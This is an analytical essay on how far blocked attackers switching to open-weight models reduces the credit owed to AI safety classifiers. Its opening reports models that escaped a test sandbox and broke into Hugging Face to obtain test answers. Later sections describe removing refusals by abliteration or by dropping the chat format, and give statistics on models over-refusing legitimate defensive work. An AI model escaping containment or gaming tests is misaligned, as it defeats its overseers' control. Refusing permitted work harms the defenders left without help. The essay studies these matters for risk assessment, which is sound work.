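The Hugging Face case looked different after OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July, five days after the disclosure, that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software vulnerabilities, with their refusals reduced and without the classifiers it uses on public products. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Redwood Research, which helped investigate, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part.

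Hugging Face had written that safeguards blocked its own team while the attacker was bound by no usage policy. This was true of the attacker only because OpenAI had turned off its safeguards for a test. No classifier had blocked a malicious user, and no one had moved to an open-weight model to carry out the attack. WWT acknowledges that the incident shows how capable a leading model is at attacking when its refusals are removed, "which is precisely why those refusals exist". It still concludes that refusals on hosted models do little to stop determined attackers, but the attacker in this incident never faced those refusals, so the incident can't show whether they would have worked.

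The two sides also did different work. GLM-5.2 read a log and decoded what an intruder had already done, whereas OpenAI's models found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them to get from one company's systems into another's. A model can be good enough for the first job but not the second. Similarly, DeepSeek's help with a vaccine design doesn't show that it could help equally well with a weapon. The researcher hasn't yet tested the design, so it isn't clear how good that help was.

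Another article about open-weight models, in Lawfare, finds that expert attackers can use them to work faster and find more vulnerabilities, but that attackers can't simply ask one to run a whole campaign automatically. If so, an expert blocked by a hosted model may lose little, while a less skilled attacker loses much more.

Even legitimate users may have moved for reasons other than refusals. An article in Lawfare about the Hugging Face case gives three reasons for American companies to choose Chinese open-weight models: they cost less, companies can run them on their own hardware, and they have proved capable at security work. Eliminating false refusals would not remove the first two reasons. A developer also couldn't accept every user who claims to be responding to an attack, because CNA reports that attackers in recent AI-enabled breaches had tricked models by presenting their work as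 defence.

Talos says that state-sponsored attackers "simply moved" to self-hosted models after providers banned them, but gives no source. Some attackers still use hosted models. Anthropic's September threat report (2026) lists suspected state-sponsored groups and financially motivated criminals among those it had found misusing Claude. Anthropic can't see attackers who have left, so its report doesn't show how many did. Lawfare mentions one hacker who used two hosted models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. Those requests went to models where a classifier could have blocked them, contrary to WWT's claim that the rules affect only people who follow them. But the safeguards on the two models evidently didn't stop the attacks.

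## The view that weaker alternatives preserve the credit

People who make the displacement argument assume that a blocked attacker loses little by switching models. Supporters of strict classifiers reply that the attacker has to settle for a weaker model and will do less harm with it. They can accept that unguarded models are easy to get, and even that every blocked attacker will try one.

Suppose 100 attackers would each have a 10% chance of success with the best guarded model and a 4% chance with the best open-weight one. If no classifier blocks them, about ten succeed. If a classifier blocks all 100 and they all switch, about four succeed. Switching cancels 40% of the credited reduction, but the classifier still prevents about six attacks. These numbers are illustrative, and the real ones depend on how much worse the alternative is at the attacker's particular task.

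### Anthropic's claim about biology

In August 2026, Anthropic made a very strong claim of this kind about biological weapons, writing that its own assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, a blocked attacker has no equal substitute, even among other companies' hosted models. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its safeguards, which send blocked biology requests to Opus 5, a model the company says can't help a malicious user as much.

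Outsiders can't check the claim from Anthropic's announcement, because it includes no test results for any other company's model. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but that compares the model with people. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it tested Kimi K3, whose parameters the Chinese company Moonshot had planned to release about ten days before the announcement.

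The claim may also be truer of some attackers than others. Anthropic mentions state weapons programmes among those that could benefit. These programmes presumably already employ specialists, who may be able to provide some of what a novice could get only from Fable 5.

### What open-weight models will answer

A blocked attacker needs another model that will answer, and open-weight models usually do. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had 15 specialists write 542 test prompts and tested 52 models from ten developers on them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous prompts, the least cautious refused under 10%, and the best-scoring open-weight model refused less than half.

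The dangerous prompts included 249 that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse no matter who asks, and 149 about research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. Another 144 prompts were harmless, and almost every model answered almost all of them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found something similar when it tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used after its break-in. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but was more cautious than other Chinese models.

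CAISI mentions "abliteration", altering a model's parameters to suppress its tendency to refuse, as one method for removing an open-weight model's refusals. Sometimes it is enough to drop the usual chat format, which anyone running the model can do. Turner (2026), in *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, describes a weekend project that tested Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on 75 biology prompts. The model refused 65 of them in the chat format and none without it.

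SecureBio concludes that even the best safeguards on closed-weight models offer little practical security if highly capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. It is hard to establish whether open-weight models are capable enough to meet that condition. SecureBio puts their lag at about four months, but its benchmark measures refusals, not biological skill, and it lists scoring the quality of answers as future work. CAISI's biology test likewise measures compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a model could score well with wrong answers. An attacker blocked by Fable 5 could get an answer elsewhere quite easily, but these tests can't establish whether it would be equally useful.

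### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers have better measurements of the gap for general ability and for cyberattacks. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day in the period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading model had not been significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Turner calls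 this definition generous, and Epoch's estimate of the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

Even six months may understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. Companies also don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

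Governments have tested cyber skills more directly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It based the estimate on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

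On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On the network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also warns that these results don't show the gap in other capabilities, so they neither support nor undermine Anthropic's claim about biology.

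CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 as similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber skills and to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, in overall ability. Earlier in the year, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the frontier, but on UK AISI's short tasks it was only five months behind. The choice of test can evidently change the estimated lag by several months.

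A newer estimate is towards the longer end of the British range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, trailed by six to seven months.

### What a lag in months says about harm

A developer can use a lag in months to estimate how long its model's abilities will stay out of reach of people using open-weight models. The lag doesn't measure how far apart the models are now, which also depends on how fast the best ones are improving. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another general index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, a level a closed model had first reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5, the leading closed model, already scored 60.

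The same thing happened with exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. In early July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the ExploitBench benchmark and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, according to CAISI. Later that month, Kimi K3 raised the best open-weight score to 32%, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The gap grew from about 36 points to about 44, even though the open-weight models had improved. The testers may have changed some settings between the two reports, since GLM-5.2's score rose to 24% in the second.

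Harm also doesn't have to increase steadily with a model's score, so a classifier's credit can vary even when the lag between closed and open-weight models stays the same. Suppose the best closed model scores 90 on some scale of skill and the best open-weight model scores 70. If an attack requires 80, only the closed model can help with it, and a classifier that blocks the request keeps nearly all of its credit. If the attack requires 60, either model will do, and the block achieves almost nothing. If it requires 95, neither model is good enough, so there was no risk to remove.

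Real attacks don't have such clean cut-offs, because attackers bring their own skills. An expert might supply what the weaker model lacks and succeed at the attack that requires 80. So a lag measured on models working alone is a poor guide to what a skilled person loses by switching.

### A gap that depends on the request

In one well-documented case, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to write code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the same job on eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. All eight produced the same demonstration, so an attacker whom Fable 5 refused could have got it from any of them.

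Anthropic had an interest in this result because the US government had put export controls on Fable 5 after learning of Amazon's report, and the company wanted to show that the bypass was minor. But the result is awkward for Anthropic because it had just trained a classifier to block the technique.

Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, includes this kind of comparison. One of its four criteria is "capability gain", meaning how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools. The score is low if weaker models can do the same thing and high if the jailbreak could significantly speed up even experts. This criterion is close to the marginal-risk test that Kapoor and colleagues proposed for open-weight models. A developer that applied the criterion to blocks as well as jailbreaks would claim very little credit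 for blocking Amazon's request.

The gap is much wider for harder attacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the leading American models run with classifiers switched off. The comparison is useful for judging risk credit because it measures the help that classifiers are supposed to withhold.

In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code. The leading models achieved this for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. The table compares these results with those for easier tasks.

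| Task | Open-weight model | Leading closed models | Open-weight result as a share of the closed result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit demonstration from Amazon's report | Kimi K2.7 succeeded | Fable 5 succeeded | 100% | Anthropic |
| Graduate-level science questions | GLM-5.2: 91.4% | Mythos Preview: 92.9% | 98% | CAISI |
| Average progress in a 32-step network attack | Kimi K3: 17 steps | 28.5 steps | 60% | UK AISI and CAISI |
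| Overall exploit score | Kimi K3: 32% | 76.2% | 42% | UK AISI and CAISI; The Decoder |
| Completing the whole network attack | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | 6 or 7 of 10 attempts | about 15% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Arbitrary code execution in Chrome | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 flaws | 0% | UK AISI and CAISI |

The two network results come from the same test, in which Kimi K3 got 60% as far as the leading models on average but finished the attack only about 15% as often, because a single step that a model can't manage keeps it from finishing. An attacker who only wants a foothold in the network loses less by switching than one who needs to complete the attack.

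These percentages are not estimates of relative harm. Ten attempts is a small sample, and a model with a 2% chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 about 44% of the time. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the results suggest that no single number for the gap can be right for every request.

This has different consequences for having a classifier and for making it stricter. Even a moderate classifier should fairly easily recognise a request to build a complete chain of exploits, and that is the kind of request for which an attacker loses most by switching to a weaker model. A strict threshold mostly adds blocks on borderline requests. If those resemble the one in Amazon's report, the extra blocks prevent little harm. The exception is a dangerous request disguised as routine work, and Anthropic gives such requests as one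 reason for its wide safety margin. The extra credit for a stricter classifier depends on how many more of these disguised requests it catches.

### When open-weight models reach the dangerous level

The main objection to this view is that open-weight models are only temporarily weaker. Once one can do a dangerous task well enough, a blocked attacker can switch to it without losing much, and most of the credit for blocking the request disappears. If open-weight models reach a capability after six months, a developer that claims a full year of credit for blocking it overstates the risk reduction for the second half of the year.

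The loss is also permanent. UK AISI points out that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, because people can copy it and run it on private systems. It therefore treats the gap as preparation time for defenders. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a similar conclusion from the British results and describes a shrinking gap between the models that companies can control and those that anyone can use.

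In April 2026, UK AISI measured some of its largest jumps in cyber ability so far, in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the lag of four to seven months also holds for these models, open-weight models should match them between August and November, though UK AISI is careful not to predict this.

Some of the later evidence fits that schedule. Kimi K3's one complete network attack in July showed that an open-weight model could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself, once it had initial access. GLM-5.3, which became open-weight in August, then came close to Mythos in the Chrome test that Tom's Hardware reported. That test must have differed in some way from the government test in which Kimi K3 scored zero, because Mythos succeeded in only about 14% of its runs, while the leading models in the government test succeeded on almost half of the flaws. GLM-5.3's advance on Kimi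 K3 may therefore be smaller than it looks.

In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could also turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Epoch's cyber index still placed the model six to seven months behind the leaders. An open-weight model can therefore be dangerous at one kind of attack while trailing overall, so a classifier's credit is likely to end at different times for different requests.

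Developers of open-weight models could delay the expiry by withholding dangerous abilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models before release, and that Alibaba kept the parameters of its latest flagship private. China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. These steps might lengthen the gap for cyberattacks, but they don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

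Removing abilities selectively may also be difficult. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot stripped dangerous cyber data from a model that still came within a few points of Mythos 5 on a key benchmark. The United States has less direct influence over these releases, and its voluntary reviews of advanced models don't so far cover open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, partly because defenders need them, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

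Strict classifiers might themselves slow the rate at which weaker models catch up. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. One way to extract capabilities is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. If so, one possible reason is that American models refuse to provide the answers a copier would need. A classifier would then deserve some credit for keeping dangerous skills out of open-weight models, as well as for blocking attackers directly. This is speculative, and a developer would need evidence before counting the extra credit.

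A developer can also earn new credit by releasing a better model, since the classifier then guards abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. The developer doesn't regain credit for the older abilities, but the delay may have been useful. If a software company finds and fixes a flaw during those months, attackers who later get a capable open-weight model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. A few months probably help less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and detection systems usually take longer to develop. Anthropic also can't use the lag estimates for cyberattacks to predict how long its claim of unique biological capabilities will remain true.

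## Calculating how much credit remains

A third view is that displacement reduces a classifier's credit without cancelling it. The reduction depends on how many blocked attackers go elsewhere and how much help they find there. Putting both numbers into the formula that process engineers use for bypasses shows what each side of the dispute has to assume.

### The discount for displacement

The calculation needs three quantities:

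- m, the classifier's miss rate;
- s, the share of blocked malicious users who switch to another model or method;
- c, the relative capability of what they switch to.

If c is 1, the alternative is as useful to the attacker as the guarded model, and if c is 0, it is useless. The value of c should be based on harm, not benchmark scores. For the attackers in the earlier example, whose chance of success fell from 10% to 4% when they switched, c was 0.4.

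A malicious user can get help in two ways. The classifier may miss the request, which happens with probability m. Or it may block the request, with probability 1 − m, after which a share s of users switch and get a fraction c of the help. Adding the two gives the effective probability of failure on demand (PFD):

effective PFD = m + (1 − m) × s × c

The plant formula can be rearranged as PFD + (1 − PFD) × b, so the two formulas match if the bypass share b equals s × c. The product s × c is the offset, the share of blocked harm that reappears elsewhere.

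In an illustrative case, the classifier has a miss rate of 0.05, s is 0.6 and c is 0.3. One unit of harm is the average harm from a malicious attempt that the guarded model answers, so 1,000 malicious attempts cause 1,000 units without a classifier. With the classifier, 50 attempts get through and cause 50 units. Of the 950 blocked users, 570 switch and cause 0.3 units each, or 171 units together. The total is 221 units, so the effective PFD is 0.221 and the credit falls from twentyfold to about 4.5-fold.

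Making the classifier stricter barely helps. With a miss rate of 0.01, the total is 188 units and the credit is about 5.3, compared with the hundredfold reduction the developer would have claimed. Even a perfect classifier leaves 180 units, because 600 of the 1,000 blocked users still switch. The credit cannot exceed 1 ÷ (s × c), which is about 5.6 here.

| Offset (s × c) | Credit with a miss rate of 0.05 | Credit with a miss rate of 0.01 | Harm saved by tightening, per 1,000 attempts |
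|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 40 units |
| 0.05 | 10 | 17 | 38 units |
| 0.18 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 33 units |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 20 units |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4 units |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Displacement looks worse in the credit columns than in the last column, which shows harm prevented. An offset of 0.18 removes more than three-quarters of the twentyfold credit, but the classifier still prevents 78% of the harm, compared with 95% if nobody switched. A developer deciding whether the classifier is worth having should look at the harm prevented, but one that needs a tenfold reduction to stay within its risk limit should look at the credit. At this offset, no classifier can achieve that reduction.

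Adding more safeguards to the same model doesn't raise the ceiling either. The account reviews in an earlier example doubled the credit to fortyfold, but with an offset of 0.18 they raise it only from about 4.5 to 5.0, because users can switch models just as easily after the developer closes their account as after it blocks a request. Measures outside the model, such as fixing vulnerable software, don't have this problem because they work whichever model an attacker uses.

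Displacement cancels the credit completely only if s × c equals 1, meaning that every blocked attacker switches and none loses anything by switching. If 90% switch to something 90% as good, the offset is 0.81 and the classifier still prevents about 18% of the harm. But the displacement argument can be nearly right that stricter thresholds add little, even if it is wrong about classifiers in general. In the table, tightening the threshold at an offset of 0.9 saves only four units per 1,000 attempts.

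### Different attackers, different discounts

Using a single s and a single c for all attackers can hide large differences between them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit or inconsistent. It proposes describing each type of attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Most of these would affect both how easily an attacker can switch and how much they lose by switching.

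Multiplying the average share of attackers who switch (s) by the average relative usefulness of their alternatives (c) gives the wrong offset when s and c rise together. Suppose half of the attackers are experts, of whom 90% switch to an alternative half as useful to them, and half are novices, of whom 30% switch to one a tenth as useful. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.3, but the true offset is 0.24 instead of their product, 0.18, and the credit is about 3.6. If each expert's attempt also does nine times as much harm as a novice's, the offset rises to 0.41 and the credit falls to about 2.3.

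The miss rate probably varies in the same way, since experts are better at finding jailbreaks. It should also count blocked users who stay with the guarded model and eventually get through by rewording the request. The earlier test results suggest that c changes with the task. A developer would do better to calculate a separate credit for each kind of attacker and attack, then weight the results by the potential harm.

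### When a stricter threshold increases harm

So far the formula contains only malicious users. Legitimate users who leave after false refusals can also add to the total indirectly, for example when a slow response to a break-in lets the damage spread. If L is the harm that arises in this way per 1,000 malicious attempts, then:

total harm = 1,000 × [m + (1 − m) × s × c] + L

In the example, tightening the classifier reduces the first term by about 33 units, from 221 to 188. The stricter setting therefore increases total harm if it adds more than that to L. In general, the break-even point is 1,000 × (the fall in m) × (1 − s × c), so when displacement brings back more harm, a smaller increase in harm from legitimate users is enough to outweigh the benefit of tightening.

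In the earlier comparison of thresholds, tightening added about 450,000 false refusals per 1,000 malicious requests. At this offset, tightening therefore causes more harm than it prevents if the average extra refusal does more than about 1/13,700 of the harm of an answered malicious request. If no blocked attacker switched to another model, the limit would be 1/11,250.

Such harm can arise when an organisation moves all its work to an unguarded model, because a malicious employee then no longer has to look for an alternative. Under the strict setting, an attempt on the guarded model causes 0.188 units of harm on average, including the effect of displacement. An attempt on the organisation's new model causes 0.3 units, an increase of 0.112. For this alone to cancel the saving of 33 units, about 290 of every 1,000 malicious attempts would have to come from inside organisations that the tightening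 had driven away. A change in one developer's threshold seems unlikely to have that large an effect.

False refusals could also raise s and c themselves, because legitimate customers who switch bring money to the companies that host and develop unguarded models, and they recommend tools to one another. If the tightening raised c from 0.30 to about 0.36, or s from 0.60 to about 0.71, the extra harm from displaced attackers would cancel the whole reduction in harm, even with L at zero. One developer's stricter threshold probably wouldn't raise either that much, but several developers tightening together might. Both this effect and the size of L depend on what legitimate users do after a false refusal.

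### How the discount grows over time

The values of s and c also change as attackers find better alternatives. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) offers a way to think about this, using a model that compares four policies for a developer with a dangerous but useful AI system: keeping access controlled, giving the system to selected defenders before releasing it publicly, releasing the parameters at once with safeguards, or releasing them at once with almost none.

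Under controlled access, each group of actors has to wait for an adequate substitute, which it might develop, steal, distil from the original or get from a foreign competitor. Commey assumes that each group acquires one at a constant rate, λ. The chance that a member of the group has a substitute by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, who wait about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 a year for defenders, who wait about 1.43 years. Commey labels these values illustrative.

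Commey's first proposition adds up how long each group has access to a substitute, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate of ρ, the total is λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]. This total rises with λ, so restricting the model leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At the baseline rates and Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 73% of the discounted access that an immediate release would have given, and defenders get about 67%.

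The second proposition gives the capability a release would add by a particular date. For a group that gains q from the model, this is q × e^(−λt), because release only helps those who would still lack a substitute. After one year, about 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack one, so if the model is equally useful to both, release adds more to the defenders. Commey assumes that opportunistic attackers, by contrast, have almost no way to get a substitute, so release gives them nearly the full benefit, which restriction would withhold.

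Neither proposition shows that releasing a model is better. If defenders found substitutes much faster than adversaries, with rates of 1.5 and 0.2, release would add about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders after a year. Even at the baseline, giving defenders a head start of about 1.7 years comes out better than immediate release in Commey's full welfare calculation. The ranking depends heavily on the assumed parameter ranges. Controlled access came out best in 18% of 2,048 parameter combinations, compared with 8% when the ranges were narrower and 32% when they were wider.

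Applying the same rates to a classifier also requires assuming that attackers switch as soon as they have an adequate substitute and lose nothing by switching. For sophisticated adversaries at Commey's baseline rate, a classifier with a miss rate of 0.05 starts with its full twentyfold credit, which falls to about 4 after three months, 2.4 after six and 1.6 after a year. The average over the first year is about 2.6. For opportunists who never find a substitute, the credit stays at 20. The credit that remains after a year therefore depends much more on which group does most of the harm than on the classifier.

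These figures are even less certain than the ones they come from. The calculation assumes that attackers find substitutes at a constant rate, which implies that they are most likely to find one right after the launch. The lags of several months described earlier suggest that few would have one at first and many would get one soon after a strong open-weight release. The calculation also treats the groups' waiting times as independent, but every group can download a newly released open-weight model on the same day. The groups then differ in their ability to run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3. Finally, the calculation counts a substitute as either adequate or absent, so it can't represent one that is 30% as good.

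Commey also lists six unmeasured quantities that would be needed for a real decision. One is the time sophisticated actors take to find a substitute by any route. Another, on false refusals, is how likely a provider's controls are to block legitimate defensive work and how long it takes to get an exception.

### Whether to discount the classifier or count a second scenario

Leaving the classifier's PFD unchanged is defensible. In layer of protection analysis, a layer fails only if it doesn't act when needed, and a classifier that blocks an attacker has acted. If the attacker then uses another company's model, that is a second scenario with its own initiating event, in which the first company has no protection layer to credit. On this account, the classifier keeps its PFD of 0.05 and the 171 units of displaced harm go on a separate line, but the total is still 221 units.

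A chemical company has to add up its scenarios before comparing them with its risk limit, so it would find the 171 units. An AI developer can easily count only the first scenario, because the second happens on someone else's model. That model's developer may leave it out too, reasoning that attackers could already get similar help elsewhere.

The two accounts can be reconciled by estimating the harm that would have occurred if the developer had never released the model. If attackers with no guarded model to use look elsewhere as often as blocked attackers do, the 1,000 attempts would cause 180 units of harm. Clymer and colleagues subtract this kind of baseline in their safety case.

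| Per 1,000 malicious attempts | Total harm | Harm added by the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer never releases the model | 180 units | 0 |
| Release without a classifier | 1,000 units | 820 units |
| Release with a miss rate of 0.05 | 221 units | 41 units |
| Release with a miss rate of 0.01 | 188 units | 8 units |

The classifier with a miss rate of 0.05 cuts the added harm twentyfold, from 820 to 41 units, and the stricter one cuts it a hundredfold, to about 8. A developer can correctly claim these credits for the risk its own model adds, whatever the offset, but not for total risk, which falls 4.5-fold with the first classifier and 5.3-fold with the stricter one. Switching to the stricter classifier removes four-fifths of the remaining harm the model adds, but only about 15% of the remaining total harm to society.

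Each account has a practical weakness. The offset changes when competitors release models, whereas a developer can test its own miss rate and get a result that doesn't depend on them. Developers could also abuse the offset. Zhang notes that comparisons of marginal risk need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. A company that wanted to loosen its safeguards could therefore choose a baseline with generous assumptions about its rivals' models. But a regulator that looked only at the risk from each model would see a fivefold improvement from the stricter threshold and have no reason to ask how it affected legitimate users. The separate-scenario method is better for checking whether a developer has done its job, but total harm, including L, is the right measure for choosing a threshold.

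### What developers' policies count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, uses both accounts. For each threat, Anthropic promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risks, even if the model adds little to the risk from the whole industry.

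A second analysis applies if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because other companies' systems already pose unavoidable risks. Anthropic must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy is enough.

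The comparison with competitors would help Anthropic estimate c, but the policy doesn't require it to measure how many blocked users switch. Under the policy, other companies' models are only a possible reason to proceed. The procedure doesn't require Anthropic to reduce the credit it gives its own classifiers.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model could replace experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In a footnote, Anthropic suggests judging this against a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so that later open-weight releases can't make a new model look harmless by comparison.

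Before February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The company now argues that society should care about "the risk to the ecosystem as a whole", and that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research group, says it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

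Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with a "High" dangerous capability until that model's own safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. The formula gives some support to the exception described earlier for when rivals are less careful, because a capable unguarded model raises the offset and reduces what strict safeguards can achieve. But OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, so the exception would not let it match the least careful competitor.

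Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. The clause may not last. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May, but in August the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### What the EU code counts

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) uses the per-model account almost throughout. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Those who do must identify the systemic risks "stemming from the model", estimate them and release the model only if those risks are acceptable. Their report to the EU's AI Office must compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place to its risks at full capability, which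 is close to the comparison used to calculate a classifier's risk credit.

The code treats other companies' models as background information. It lists market analyses of their capabilities as one example of what a developer might gather, and developers must take into account whatever they gather. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for people circumventing or disabling safeguards. A user who abandons the guarded model for another does neither, so the margin as written doesn't cover displacement.

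The code does accept a full displacement argument in one case, model theft. Developers must protect their models against theft, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The code has no matching exemption for safeguards against misuse, so a developer can't drop its classifier just because a better open-weight model exists.

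There are good reasons to treat the two differently. A thief who can steal a model can probably also run a downloaded one, so s × c may well be close to 1, but many people who misuse a hosted chatbot have neither the hardware nor the skill to do so. The exemption is still cruder than the formula because it compares overall capabilities, and a model that is generally weaker than an open-weight one could still be better at one dangerous task.

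None of these documents specifies how much credit a classifier may claim or how much displacement should reduce it. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, from November 2025, found that companies' safety frameworks lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking a model's capabilities to that level. A developer that has not set an acceptable level of risk can calculate that its credit has fallen from 20 to 4.5, but it cannot tell whether 4.5 is enough.

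## What legitimate users do after a false refusal

The indirect harm L depends on how often classifiers block legitimate work, what the blocked users do next and how much harm results if they leave. Blocked users can reword the request, do the work by hand, drop it, apply for looser safeguards or switch to another model, which may also be guarded. Researchers have tested fairly directly how often models refuse legitimate work, but most of the evidence on what users do next is indirect.

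### How often models refuse legitimate work

Some of the best evidence for cybersecurity comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 exchanges between defenders and AI models at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers, who work at the AI company Scale AI, treated every request as legitimate because it came from a defender in an authorised exercise. The refusal rate varied greatly with the task.

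| Task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a computer harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or permission to do the work, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Students might have mentioned these things mainly when asking for something risky, so Campbell and colleagues removed the mentions and tried the requests again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the mentions caused most of the difference. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, and the models may have learned to treat the claim as a sign of a jailbreak.

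Some of the refusals were easy to understand. One student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student wanted it for a competition try-out, but the program would work just as well on someone else's network.

The percentages are probably too high, because Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for phrases typical of refusals. In a check of 200 answers, this method counted 50% as refusals, whereas human readers counted 35%. That sample must have contained far more refusals than the full set, so the same correction may not apply to the overall figure of 12.2%.

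The three models in the study also date from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. Campbell and colleagues looked for refusals in the text the models wrote, so their results reflect how developers trained those models more than the effect of the separate safety classifiers that now block many requests.

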